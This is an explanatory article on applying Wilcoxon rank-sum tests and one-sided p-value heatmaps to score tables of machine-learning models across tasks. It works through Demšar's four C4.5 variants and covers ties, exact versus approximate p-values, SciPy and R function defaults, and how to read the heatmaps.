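# Wilcoxon rank-sum tests and p-value heatmaps for comparing machine-learning models across many tasks

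## Comparing models on many tasks

Machine-learning researchers judge a model by running it on benchmarks, which are collections of problems with known answers and a rule for scoring the model's output. Researchers who propose a new model usually test it alongside several older models on many problems or data sets. They must then decide whether the new model is better or scored higher by chance. One common method is to compare each pair of models with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two groups of numbers by their rank order. The resulting p-values are then shown in a coloured matrix called a p-value heatmap. The conclusions a heatmap can support depend on the scores used and the kinds of chance that affect them.

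### The score table

Researchers start with a table that has one column per model and one row per task. A task is a benchmark problem or data set on which every model is scored. Each cell holds one value of a metric such as accuracy, the share of right answers. If researchers run a model several times on a task, they usually use the average as the task-level score. These tables quickly become large. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, reviewed 101 papers on models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. The median paper had 5 learning algorithms, 10 data sets and 3 metrics, which makes 150 cells.

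The running example is a smaller table from *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006). It compares four versions of C4.5, Ross Quinlan's program for learning decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions. The metric is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The versions differ in how they set *m*, the smallest number of examples allowed at an end point of the tree, and *cf*, a confidence level that controls how much of the tree the program prunes. Plain C4.5 fixes *m* at 0 and *cf* at 0.25. The other versions choose *m*, *cf* or both by trying a list of values on the training data. Each cell is the average AUC over five rounds of cross-validation, in which the program trains on four fifths of the data and is tested on the remaining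 fifth.

| Task | C4.5 (plain) | C4.5+m | C4.5+cf | C4.5+m+cf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (a sample) | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.798 |
| breast cancer | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.590 | 0.569 |
| breast cancer wisconsin | 0.954 | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.967 |
| cmc | 0.628 | 0.661 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| ionosphere | 0.882 | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.898 |
| iris | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.916 | 0.931 |
| liver disorders | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.609 | 0.685 |
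| lung cancer | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.563 | 0.625 |
| lymphography | 0.775 | 0.838 | 0.866 | 0.875 |
| mushroom | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| primary tumor | 0.940 | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.962 |
| rheum | 0.619 | 0.666 | 0.614 | 0.669 |
| voting | 0.972 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| wine | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.946 | 0.970 |
| mean | 0.805 | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.827 |

The bottom row is a plain average, which Demšar did not print. The table is a worked example small enough to check by hand, and it has no bearing on which model to use today.

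Tuning *cf* raises C4.5's average score slightly, from 0.805 to 0.809, but C4.5+cf wins on seven data sets, loses on six and ties on one. Its higher average comes entirely from lymphography, where it scores 0.866 against 0.775 for plain C4.5. Without that data set, plain C4.5 has the higher average, 0.807 against 0.804.

Demšar objected to averages partly because one excellent or disastrous result can outweigh a dozen ordinary ones. He also doubted that scores on unrelated data sets are comparable. A gain of 0.02 on the wine data, where every version scores above 0.94, may not be equivalent to the same gain on the breast cancer data, where every version scores below 0.6. He made an exception for sets of related problems, such as patient databases for one disease from several hospitals.

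The trouble is common in current leaderboards. Oh (2026), in *Position*, took ten public ones, covering language, speech, vision, video, tabular data and time series, and compared every pair among the top models, some 1,700 pairs in all. For each pair Oh asked whether the model with the better mean also

- led by more than 0.2 standard deviations of the task-by-task differences,
- won on more than 60% of the tasks, and
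- kept its lead unless one removed more than a fifth of the tasks.

The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% on a benchmark of school and university subjects to 75% on a time-series benchmark. The comparison of C4.5+cf with plain C4.5 fails all three checks. C4.5+cf leads by about 0.12 standard deviations and wins on half the tasks, and dropping one task in fourteen reverses the order.

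Those rates should be discounted somewhat because the thresholds are conventions, a pair counts as fragile if it misses any one of them, and the top twenty models on a leaderboard are bound to have similar scores. On the school-subjects benchmark, the rate fell as Oh widened the comparison from the top 10 models to the top 60. Oh also grants that the mean is a sensible guide for an engineer who must pick a model quickly, but objects to treating it as proof that one model is consistently better across tasks.

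### Where chance enters

If researchers repeated a comparison from the beginning, the scores would be different. They might choose other tasks, the tasks might contain other test items, and each model might have a luckier or unluckier run.

The choice of tasks matters most when a paper has few of them. Demšar's 14 data sets come from a much larger public collection, and another 14 could have favoured another version of C4.5. Klüttermann et al. (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, ranked algorithms that look for unusual records, using 25, 100 and 400 data sets. Adding data sets made the rankings more stable up to a point, after which other sources of uncertainty remained. The main one was the choice of hyperparameters, the settings (like *m* and *cf*) that researchers fix before training. The mix of tasks also matters. *Benchmarks Are Not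 Atomic* (2025) describes 100 simulated test sets of 1,000 questions under each of four sampling schemes. Changing the mix of subjects changed language models' scores and ranks, and reversed the order of some pairs.

A model's score depends partly on which test items were chosen, and this is ordinary sampling error. A model that solves 79.2% of 500 pass-or-fail problems has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a rival one point behind may be just as good. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software-engineering problems. (They count as items if a paper gives the benchmark one row, and as tasks if it gives each problem its own row.) In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined a snapshot of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 models, two of them tied for the lead at 79.2%. The top model on a long list of noisy scores has probably had some luck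 with the problems, and Xu and colleagues estimated that luck at 0.9 points by repeatedly redrawing the problems and ranking the models again. The leaderboard's record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Results vary between runs because of random seeds, random sampling of a language model's output, and any other differences between executions of the same program. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of coding agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 AUC, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the highest and lowest of the six combinations' averages. Comparisons based on three runs per combination put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

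Other evidence suggests that runs matter much less. Klüttermann et al. found the effect of random seeds comparatively negligible. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, reports three runs per task for eight agents. An agent's overall score varied between rounds with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same two agents came first and second every time and the same one came last.

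The number of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. An agent's reward on a single task in *Accelerate Bench* varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but averaging over tasks cancelled most of that variation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had only one task, so they could not reduce variation this way.

Demšar's method combines runs into one score per model and data set before any testing. It requires only that each score be a reliable estimate of the model's performance on that data set. The sample size is therefore the number of data sets, 14 in the example, regardless of how many test items or cross-validation rounds went into each score.

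### The terms of a significance test

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, usually the assumption that there is no difference. For the first two columns of the table, the null hypothesis would be that C4.5 and C4.5+m perform equally well.

The *p-value* measures how well the data fit that assumption. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, define it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the observed one. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten tosses. A one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one stated direction, gives a p-value of 11/1024, or 0.011, the probability that a fair coin lands heads nine or more times. A two-sided test also counts nine or more tails, so its p-value is 22/1024, or 0.021.

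The calculation assumed a fair coin, so the 2.1% cannot be the probability that the coin is fair. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found this misinterpretation and related errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation as well as on the null hypothesis, which is important for score tables. For example, a fair coin can produce a tiny p-value if the tosses influence one another, or if someone reports only the most striking of twenty coins.

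The *significance level*, written α, is a cut-off that researchers choose before they see the data, usually 0.05. They call a result significant if its p-value is at or below α. The coin result, with a two-sided p-value of 0.021, is significant at 0.05 but not at 0.01.

A *false positive* is a significant result where no difference exists. A researcher who compares 100 pairs of identical models at α = 0.05 should expect about five false positives.

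*Power* is the probability that a test comes out significant when a difference of a given size exists. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, ten tosses yield a significant two-sided result at 0.05 only about 15% of the time, and a hundred tosses about 98% of the time. Smaller differences take more data to detect. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues for SWE-bench Verified, in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Comparisons over data sets tend to have low power because, as Demšar noted, they usually include well below 30 data sets. A large p-value from 14 tasks may mean that two models perform alike, or only that 14 tasks were too few to detect a difference.

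Two samples are *paired* when each value in one corresponds to a particular value in the other, and *independent* when no such link exists. The columns of the example are paired. For instance, plain C4.5's 0.775 and C4.5+m's 0.838 are both scores on the lymphography data set. One model's scores on 14 data sets and another model's scores on 14 unrelated data sets would be independent.

Pairing scores by data set makes a large difference in practice. Plain C4.5's scores range from 0.583 to 1.000, mostly because some data sets are harder than others. The row-by-row differences between C4.5 and C4.5+m range only from −0.008 to +0.063, because subtraction removes the shared difficulty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) likewise recommends comparing models item by item because shared noise cancels. The rank-sum test is for independent samples, but Demšar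 advised paired tests for score tables.

### How often papers run a test

Demšar also reviewed the 491 papers in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) from 1999 to 2003. Of these, 174 compared at least two classifiers by some performance score. About 42% of those 174 used any statistical procedure for an overall comparison, with the yearly share ranging from 26% to 53%.

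Even that is generous, because Demšar's category includes plain averages and counts of wins, ties and losses. Papers that tested for significance relied almost entirely on t-tests, which compare mean scores. Some compared two algorithms, some compared a new algorithm with each older one, and some compared every pair. Only a few papers a year corrected for the number of tests, and Demšar warned against omitting this correction. He also cautioned that many papers described their methods too vaguely to classify with confidence.

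He also complained of otherwise excellent papers that drew their conclusions from a matrix of McNemar's tests on all pairs of classifiers. McNemar's test compares two classifiers on one data set by counting the items that only one of them gets right. Such a matrix closely resembles a modern p-value heatmap, apart from the colours and the choice of test.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found a lower rate among 445 papers that introduced new benchmarks for large language models at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of them, about 71 papers, used "uncertainty estimates or statistical tests" to compare results. Error bars alone were enough to qualify, so the share that ran a statistical test may be smaller. The figure is also somewhat uncertain, because on 46 papers that two reviewers coded separately, their agreement averaged 0.52 across all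 questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The 42% and 16% figures do not show a decline, because Demšar counted papers that compared classifiers, whereas Bean and colleagues counted papers whose main product was a benchmark. Habits also differ between fields. Of the 101 defect-prediction papers from 2019 to 2023 that Destefanis and colleagues audited, 46 compared p-values with a fixed significance level.

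## How the rank-sum test works

When researchers apply the rank-sum test to a score table, they compare two columns and ignore the row labels. The columns are paired, although the test is designed for independent samples. This mismatch has consequences, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. The example below uses the columns for plain C4.5 and C4.5+m.

### From scores to U

The test combines all 28 scores in one list and ranks them from 1 (lowest) to 28 (highest). Tied scores each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Both versions score 0.583 on the lung cancer data, the lowest score in the list, so each gets rank 1.5 instead of 1 and 2. The test then adds up each model's ranks.

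| Model | Ranks of its 14 scores | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | 1.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 11, 13, 15, 18, 19, 20, 21, 24, 27.5 | 192.5 |
| C4.5+m | 1.5, 3, 7.5, 9, 10, 12, 14, 16, 17, 22, 23, 25, 26, 27.5 | 213.5 |

The two sums must add up to 1 + 2 + … + 28 = 406, which is a useful check.

A rank sum is hard to read because it grows with the number of scores. Even if C4.5+m had the 14 lowest scores, its rank sum would be 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105. Subtracting that minimum gives the U statistic. If a model has n₁ scores with rank sum R, and the other model has n₂ scores, then

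U = R − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2.

U is 213.5 − 105 = 108.5 for C4.5+m and 192.5 − 105 = 87.5 for plain C4.5. The two U values always add up to n₁n₂, which here is 14 × 14 = 196.

There are 196 ways to pick one score from each model, and U counts the pairs in which a model has the higher score, with a tie counting one half. C4.5+m has the higher score in 107 pairs, the lower one in 86, and the same one in 3, so its U is 107 + 1.5 = 108.5. Only 14 of the 196 pairs compare the models on the same data set. The others compare scores on different data sets, such as C4.5+m on wine (0.978) and C4.5 on lung cancer (0.583), where C4.5+m scores much higher because wine is easier. One of the three ties is between C4.5 on liver disorders and C4.5+m on cmc, both 0.661.

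Dividing U by n₁n₂ gives the *probability of superiority*, the chance that a random score of one model exceeds a random score of the other, again with ties counting one half. For C4.5+m it is 108.5/196, or 0.55, where 0.5 would mean that neither model tends to score higher. Some papers put this quantity on a scale from −1 to 1 and call it the rank-biserial correlation. It equals the share of pairs won minus the share lost. *Bayesian Latent-Normal Inference for the Rank Sum Test, the Signed Rank Test* (van Doorn, Ly and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with star ratings of three action films (4, 3, 1) and three comedies (2, 3, 5). The action films win three of the nine pairs and lose five, so the correlation is (3 − 5)/9 = −0.22. For C4.5+m the correlation is (107 − 86)/196 = 0.11.

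Ranks keep the order of the scores and discard the distances between them. C4.5+cf's lead in the averages came entirely from lymphography. Its U against plain C4.5 is 98.5, almost exactly half of 196. If it had only matched plain C4.5 on lymphography, U would have been 98, so the result that decided the comparison of averages changes U by only half a pair. Because U depends only on order, any rescaling that preserves order, such as converting accuracies to logarithms, leaves it unchanged.

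### From U to a p-value

Whether a U of 108.5 out of 196 is surprising depends on how U varies under the null hypothesis that both models' scores come from the same distribution. If they do, every way of assigning the ranks to the two models is equally likely. The *exact* p-value comes from counting these assignments.

With three scores per model and no ties, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six ranks go to the first model. The numbers of ways that give U = 0 through U = 9 are, in order, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. If the first model wins eight of the nine pairs, U is 8. Two of the 20 ways give a U of 8 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

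The documentation for *mannwhitneyu*, a function in the Python library SciPy, has a slightly bigger example, which compares the ages at which five men and four women were diagnosed with diabetes. The women's U is 3 out of a possible 20. Of the 126 ways to split nine ranks into groups of five and four, seven give the women a U of 3 or less, so the one-sided p-value is 7/126, or 0.056. The two-sided value is twice that, 0.111.

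Counting becomes laborious as samples grow, and for decades the usual shortcut has been the normal approximation. Under the null hypothesis U has mean

n₁n₂/2

because each pair is equally likely to go either way, and variance

n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂ + 1)/12.

In the example, the mean is 98 and the variance is 196 × 29/12 = 473.7, so the standard deviation is 21.8. It would be only 7 if the 196 pairs were independent coin tosses. The pairs are far from independent because each score appears in 14 of them, and an unusually high score is the higher one in most of its 14 pairs.

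Ties reduce the variance a little. Write N for n₁ + n₂ and t for the number of scores sharing a given value. The corrected variance is

(n₁n₂/12) × [(N + 1) − Σ(t³ − t)/(N(N − 1))],

where the sum runs over all groups of tied scores. The example has three groups of two, each adding 2³ − 2 = 6, so the bracket falls from 29 to 28.98 and the standard deviation barely moves.

The rest is a matter of measuring how far U lies from its mean in standard deviations:

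z = (108.5 − 98)/21.75 = 0.48.

A standard normal variable exceeds 0.48 about 31% of the time, so the one-sided p-value is 0.31 and the two-sided one is 0.63. SciPy's default gives 0.32 and 0.65 because it first moves U half a unit towards the mean. This *continuity correction* accounts for U moving in steps while the normal curve is smooth. Reassigning the actual ranks, ties included, between the two models gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.64. The differences are too small to matter in practice, and none of these p-values gives a reason to think that C4.5+m scores higher than C4.5.

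The exact and approximate p-values do not always agree. In the diabetes example, the normal approximation gives 0.111 with the continuity correction, matching the exact value, and 0.086 without it. The approximation is worst far from the centre of the distribution. If all 14 of a model's scores beat all 14 of its rival's, the exact one-sided p-value would be 0.000000025, but the normal approximation gives 0.0000037, about 150 times as large. *Errors in wilcox family functions*, a message to the developers of the statistical programming language R, complained of this distortion in R. Both p-values are far below any usual cut-off, so the distortion rarely changes whether a result counts as significant, but it can change the p-value that a paper reports.

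Heavy ties matter more. If each of a benchmark's 500 problems has its own row, every score is a pass or a fail, so the list contains only two values. Suppose one model solves 396 problems and another solves 386. The tie correction roughly halves the variance, which lowers the two-sided p-value from 0.58 to 0.44. Because most pairs are ties, the probability of superiority is only 0.51, which is half a percentage point above 0.5 for each percentage point of difference in the pass rates.

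### Why the direction must come first

A one-sided p-value depends on which model is claimed to score higher. When comparing C4.5+m with C4.5, the p-value is 0.31 for the claim that C4.5+m scores higher and about 0.69 for the claim that C4.5 does.

The one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one when the scores differ in the claimed direction. Choosing the direction after seeing the scores therefore inflates the false-positive rate. Suppose two identical models have three scores each. Each model wins all nine pairs with probability 1/20, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05 in its favor. At α = 0.05, a researcher who chose beforehand which model to test gets a false positive in 5% of comparisons, while one who tests whichever model leads gets one in 10%.

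In SciPy's diabetes example, the one-sided test is likewise appropriate only if someone hypothesized, before seeing the ages, that women tend to be diagnosed younger. The inventors of a new model usually have such a hypothesis about their own model, but rarely about every pair of older models in the same table. The two-sided test is the safe choice for any pair without a stated direction.

### The smallest p-value a sample can give

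The sample sizes n₁ and n₂ limit how small the p-value of an exact test can be. The most extreme result is that one model wins every pair, and only one assignment of ranks produces it. The smallest one-sided p-value is therefore 1 / (n₁ + n₂ choose n₁), where the denominator is the number of ways to choose n₁ ranks out of n₁ + n₂. The smallest two-sided p-value is twice as large.

| Scores per model | Ways to deal the ranks | Smallest one-sided p | Smallest two-sided p |
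|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0040 | 0.0079 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.0000054 | 0.000011 |
| 14 | 40,116,600 | 0.000000025 | 0.000000050 |

With three scores per model, a two-sided test can never be significant at 0.05, however large the gap between the models. If one model scored 0.99 three times and the other scored 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, the p-value would be at least 0.10. With two scores per model, even a one-sided test cannot reach 0.05. A paper that lowers its cut-off because it runs many tests needs even more scores per model for any result to be significant.

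In very small samples, the normal approximation can give a p-value smaller than any the exact test can produce. Suppose one model scores 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, and another scores 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.10, the smallest possible with three scores per model. The normal approximation gives 0.081 with the continuity correction and 0.0495 without it, so a paper that used the uncorrected value would report a significant difference at the 0.05 level.

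By default, SciPy computes an exact p-value only if one of the samples has eight scores or fewer and there are no ties. Otherwise it uses the normal approximation, so a single tie can cause the switch without the user noticing. If the second model's scores were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.85, for example, the one-sided p-value would drop from 0.05 to 0.038, although the models would be no further apart than before. For small samples with ties, the documentation recommends a permutation test, which shuffles the model labels over the actual scores, so its p-value cannot fall below the limit.

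### What a small p-value is evidence of

The null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical, but the test detects some differences better than others because U measures only the probability of superiority. If that probability is not one half, a large enough sample will reveal the difference. The test can't reliably detect differences that leave the probability at one half, however large they are and however much data there is. For example, one model's scores may be more spread out around the same centre.

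Many descriptions of the test are looser than this. The *Function Reference* for GNU Octave, a free program for numerical computing, describes it as a test "for equal medians". That is true if the two distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift. Otherwise the test can give a small p-value even when the medians are equal. For example, with 15 scores per model, model A might have seven scores near 0.50, one of 0.70 and seven near 0.75, while model B has seven near 0.65, one of 0.70 and seven near 0.90. Both medians are 0.70, but model B wins 161.5 of the 225 pairs, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.04.

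The R Project's help page, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, defines the null hypothesis as a shift of zero. R can also print an estimate of the shift next to the p-value, and the page warns that this estimate is commonly mistaken for the difference between the two medians. It is the median of the differences between a score from one sample and a score from the other, which may be a different number.

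The rank-sum test can also favour the model with the lower mean. Suppose one model scores 0.70 on 90% of its tasks and 0.10 on the rest, while another scores 0.65 on every task. The first model has the lower mean, 0.64, but its probability of superiority is 0.9, so with enough tasks the test will strongly favour it. Whether that is the right answer depends on how much the low scores matter, and a researcher who cares about the mean should use a test of means.

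The rank-sum test works well with scores that are not normally distributed. Van Doorn and colleagues collect the standard large-sample results on how many scores it and the t-test need for the same power. With normally distributed data, the rank-sum test is about 95.5% as efficient, so it needs 1,000 scores where the t-test needs 955. With the exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side, the t-test needs three times as many scores as the rank-sum test. These figures apply when the distributions being compared have the same shape, and they are a poor guide to samples of five or ten. In the diabetes example, the t-test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.030 and the exact rank-sum test gives 0.056, but the t-test assumes normality, which is hard to check with nine ages.

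### When the spreads differ

The variance formula for U assumes that both models' scores have the same distribution. If the spreads differ, the formula can be wrong even when neither model is more likely to have the higher score in a random pair.

As an extreme case, suppose model A scores almost exactly 0.70 on each of 20 tasks, and model B's scores on 20 other tasks are widely scattered and equally likely to fall above or below 0.70. The probability of superiority is one half. Each of B's scores is either above all 20 of A's or below all 20, so U is 20 times the number of B's scores above 0.70, which varies like the number of heads in 20 coin tosses. The formula puts the standard deviation of U at 37, but the true value is 45. At α = 0.05, the two-sided test is significant whenever 14 or more of B's scores are above 0.70, or 6 or fewer are, which happens 11.5% of the time.

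These are not strictly false positives, since the distributions do differ. But most readers will take them as evidence that one model tends to score higher, which is false. Unequal sample sizes can raise the rate. With 10 widely spread scores and 20 tightly bunched ones, it is about the same, 10.9%, but it grows as the bunched sample gets larger relative to the other.

The Brunner-Munzel test is the standard remedy. Its null hypothesis is only that each model is equally likely to have the higher score. According to SciPy's *brunnermunzel* documentation, it assumes neither equal spreads nor identical distributions. It compares the same pairs of scores as U but estimates the variance from the data. It counts how many of the other model's scores each score beats, then measures how much these counts vary within each model. If one model's counts vary widely, as B's do in the extreme case, the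 estimated variance rises, and so does the p-value.

For C4.5 and C4.5+m, whose scores have similar spreads, the Brunner-Munzel test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.64, practically the same as the rank-sum test's. The Brunner-Munzel test still requires two independent samples, so it doesn't account for the two models being scored on the same data sets.

### One test with several names

Frank Wilcoxon proposed the test in 1945, and Henry Mann and Donald Whitney worked out its properties in 1947, so it is called the rank-sum test, the Mann-Whitney U test or various combinations of the three surnames. Some software reports the rank sum and some reports U. R labels U as W, the letter some authors use for the rank sum. The two statistics differ by a constant, so they give the same p-value.

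The more serious confusion is with Wilcoxon's other 1945 test, the signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired scores. The names are so alike that authors mix them up. *The 3rd International Planning Competition* (Long and Fox, 2011) compared programs that plan sequences of actions, all run on the same problems in a 2002 contest. It calls its method the "Wilcoxon rank-sum matched-pairs test", but the formula in its appendix ranks the differences between two programs by size and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. This is the signed-rank test, which is the right kind of test for paired data.

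Readers can often tell which test a paper used from the statistic and the sample size. With 14 scores per model, U has a maximum of 196 and a mean of 98 under the null hypothesis. The signed-rank statistic for 14 tasks has a maximum of 105 and a mean of 52.5, so a reported value of 150 must come from the rank-sum test. If a paper reports only "Wilcoxon test, p < 0.05", readers can only find out from the code.

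### Which function runs which test

Similarly named functions run different tests by default in Python and R. SciPy's `wilcoxon` runs the signed-rank test, while R's `wilcox.test`, given two columns of scores, runs the rank-sum test unless the user turns on its pairing option. A researcher who moves a script from one language to the other can therefore change the test by accident.

| Call | Test it runs | Samples | Default p-value |
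|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy: `mannwhitneyu(x, y)` | rank-sum | independent | exact if a sample has 8 scores or fewer and there are no ties, otherwise normal with tie and continuity corrections |
| SciPy: `ranksums(x, y)` | rank-sum | independent | normal, with neither correction |
| SciPy: `wilcoxon(x, y)` | signed-rank | paired | chosen automatically |
| SciPy: `brunnermunzel(x, y)` | Brunner-Munzel | independent | from a t-distribution |
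| R: `wilcox.test(x, y)` | rank-sum | independent | exact below 50 scores per sample, ties included |
| R: `wilcox.test(x, y, paired = TRUE)` | signed-rank | paired | exact below 50 pairs, ties included |

All six calls are two-sided unless the user asks for a direction.

SciPy has two functions for the rank-sum test, `ranksums` and `mannwhitneyu`, and there is little reason to use `ranksums` in new work. SciPy's *ranksums* documentation restricts the function to continuous data and refers users with ties to `mannwhitneyu`. `ranksums` also gives the p-value of 0.0495 for the two models with three scores each. A post on the Scientific Python forum, *scipy.stats*, describes a proposal to mark `ranksums` as legacy because `mannwhitneyu` does everything it does and more. Users of `mannwhitneyu` should avoid forcing its exact method on tied data, because the function then ignores the ties without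 warning.

R recently changed how it handles ties. Older versions used the normal approximation and warned that they could not compute an exact p-value. R Project (2025) announced that `wilcox.test` could now compute one when there are ties, and version 4.6.0 included the change. In *check results fuzzyRankTests*, from the automatic checks on CRAN, R's public package archive, the same test data with the same statistic, W = 8, have a p-value of 0.0076 under the old method and 0.0053 under the new one. A paper that gives the software version, the function and any options it changed lets readers reproduce its p-values exactly.

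## How the p-value heatmap is built and read

A p-value heatmap is a grid of p-values from testing every pair of models, with the models listed down the side and along the top. With k models there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. A two-sided test gives one p-value per pair. A one-sided test gives two, one for each direction, which fill all k(k − 1) cells off the diagonal. For example, ten models make 45 pairs and 90 one-sided p-values.

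### Filling the grid

In a common convention for one-sided tests, the cell in row A and column B holds the p-value for the claim that A scores higher than B. In Python, with `p` as an empty k by k array, this takes a few lines:

```python
for i, row in enumerate(models):
    for j, col in enumerate(models):
        if i != j:
            p[i, j] = mannwhitneyu(scores[row], scores[col],
                                   alternative="greater").pvalue
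```

The option `alternative="greater"` tests whether the first set of scores tends to be higher. Swapping the two sets, or writing `"less"`, flips the grid about its diagonal, so every dark cell favours the column model. With `"greater"`, dark cells also favour the column model when lower scores are better, as with error rates. The heatmap alone doesn't show which case applies, so the caption has to state the direction. Without the option, the test is two-sided and the grid is symmetric.

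Each diagonal cell compares a model with itself. U is half the number of pairs, which gives a two-sided p-value of 1 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.5. These cells carry no information, so an author can leave them blank. A script that starts from a grid of zeros and never fills the diagonal will colour it as p = 0, the strongest possible result.

Authors often sort the models from best to worst, which gathers the dark cells in one corner. Some rank the models on each task and sort by each model's average rank, but this order can depend on which other models are in the table. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with time-series classifiers. When ResNet was replaced with STSF, DrCIF moved ahead of InceptionTime, although the scores of both were unchanged. The paper sorts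 by mean score instead, because a model's mean does not depend on which other models are included. However, as Demšar pointed out, one extreme result can dominate a model's mean.

### The grid for the four versions of C4.5

In the running example, both methods give the same order: C4.5+m+cf, C4.5+m, C4.5+cf, plain C4.5. The p-values below come from the normal approximation without the continuity correction, again with a mean of 98 and a standard deviation of about 21.75.

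| Claim | U | z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5+m+cf beats C4.5 | 109.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| C4.5+m+cf beats C4.5+cf | 109 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| C4.5+m beats C4.5 | 108.5 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| C4.5+m beats C4.5+cf | 107.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| C4.5+cf beats C4.5 | 98.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| C4.5+m+cf beats C4.5+m | 97.5 | −0.02 | 0.51 |

Each cell is the p-value for the claim that the row version scores higher than the column version. Testing each pair of versions in both directions fills the grid.

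| | C4.5+m+cf | C4.5+m | C4.5+cf | C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C4.5+m+cf** | – | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| **C4.5+m** | 0.49 | – | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| **C4.5+cf** | 0.69 | 0.67 | – | 0.49 |
| **C4.5** | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.51 | – |

No cell is close to 0.05, so a heatmap with the usual cut-off would be uniformly pale. The p-values still have a faint pattern. They are 0.30 to 0.33 for the two versions that tune *m* against the two that do not, and close to 0.5 within each group.

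C4.5+m+cf has the highest mean AUC, but its p-value against C4.5+m is 0.51 because it wins slightly fewer than half of the 196 pairs. Sorting rows by mean AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that the top row has the smaller p-value in every comparison.

### Mirrored cells

The cells for "A beats B" and "B beats A" mirror each other across the diagonal. Their U values add up to 196, so one is as far above 98 as the other is below it. Their p-values in the table add up to 1, so half of the grid is redundant. A p-value of 0.97 gives the same information as the 0.03 in its mirror cell, but if the color scale makes high p-values pale, it looks much like 0.5.

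With exact p-values, two mirrored cells sum to slightly more than 1 because both include the probability of the observed U. If two models have three scores each and one wins eight of the nine pairs, its p-value is 2/20 and the mirrored one is 19/20, for a sum of 1.05. SciPy's continuity correction has a similar effect, giving 0.323 for C4.5+m over C4.5 and 0.693 for the reverse, a sum of 1.016.

A reader who scans a one-sided grid for dark cells checks both directions of every pair. If cells turn dark at 0.05, a pair has a dark cell whenever its two-sided p-value is 0.10 or less, so the reader is effectively running two-sided tests at 0.10. Among ten models that perform identically, about 4.5 of the 45 pairs would have a dark cell, compared with 2.25 pairs that would be significant in two-sided tests at 0.05.

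Deleting the lower half of the grid does not solve this. When an author sorts the models by score, the upper half contains the smaller p-value for most pairs (five of the six in the running example), so the direction of the tests still depends on the scores.

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, warn against this. Their software compares systems built on large language models and by default runs two-sided tests on all pairs. They recommend one-sided tests only if the user ordered the systems by expected quality before looking at the scores, for example by number of parameters. Otherwise the false-positive rate is no longer guaranteed. One of their own plotting routines breaks this rule by sorting the systems by their observed averages and then, unless the user asks for all pairs, running one-sided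 tests in that order.

An author can avoid the problem by plotting two-sided p-values and marking the direction separately. Lowering the cut-off in a one-sided grid from 0.05 to 0.025 has the same effect on the error rate.

### Colour scales

The simplest color scale runs evenly from p = 0 to p = 1, so most of its range covers p-values too large to count as evidence of a difference. P-values of 0.30 and 0.70 get very different colors, while 0.001 and 0.05 look nearly the same because they are only a twentieth of the scale apart.

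Other heatmaps use a few fixed shades, with breaks at values such as 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001. These are easy to read, but p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 get different shades, while 0.049 and 0.011 get the same one.

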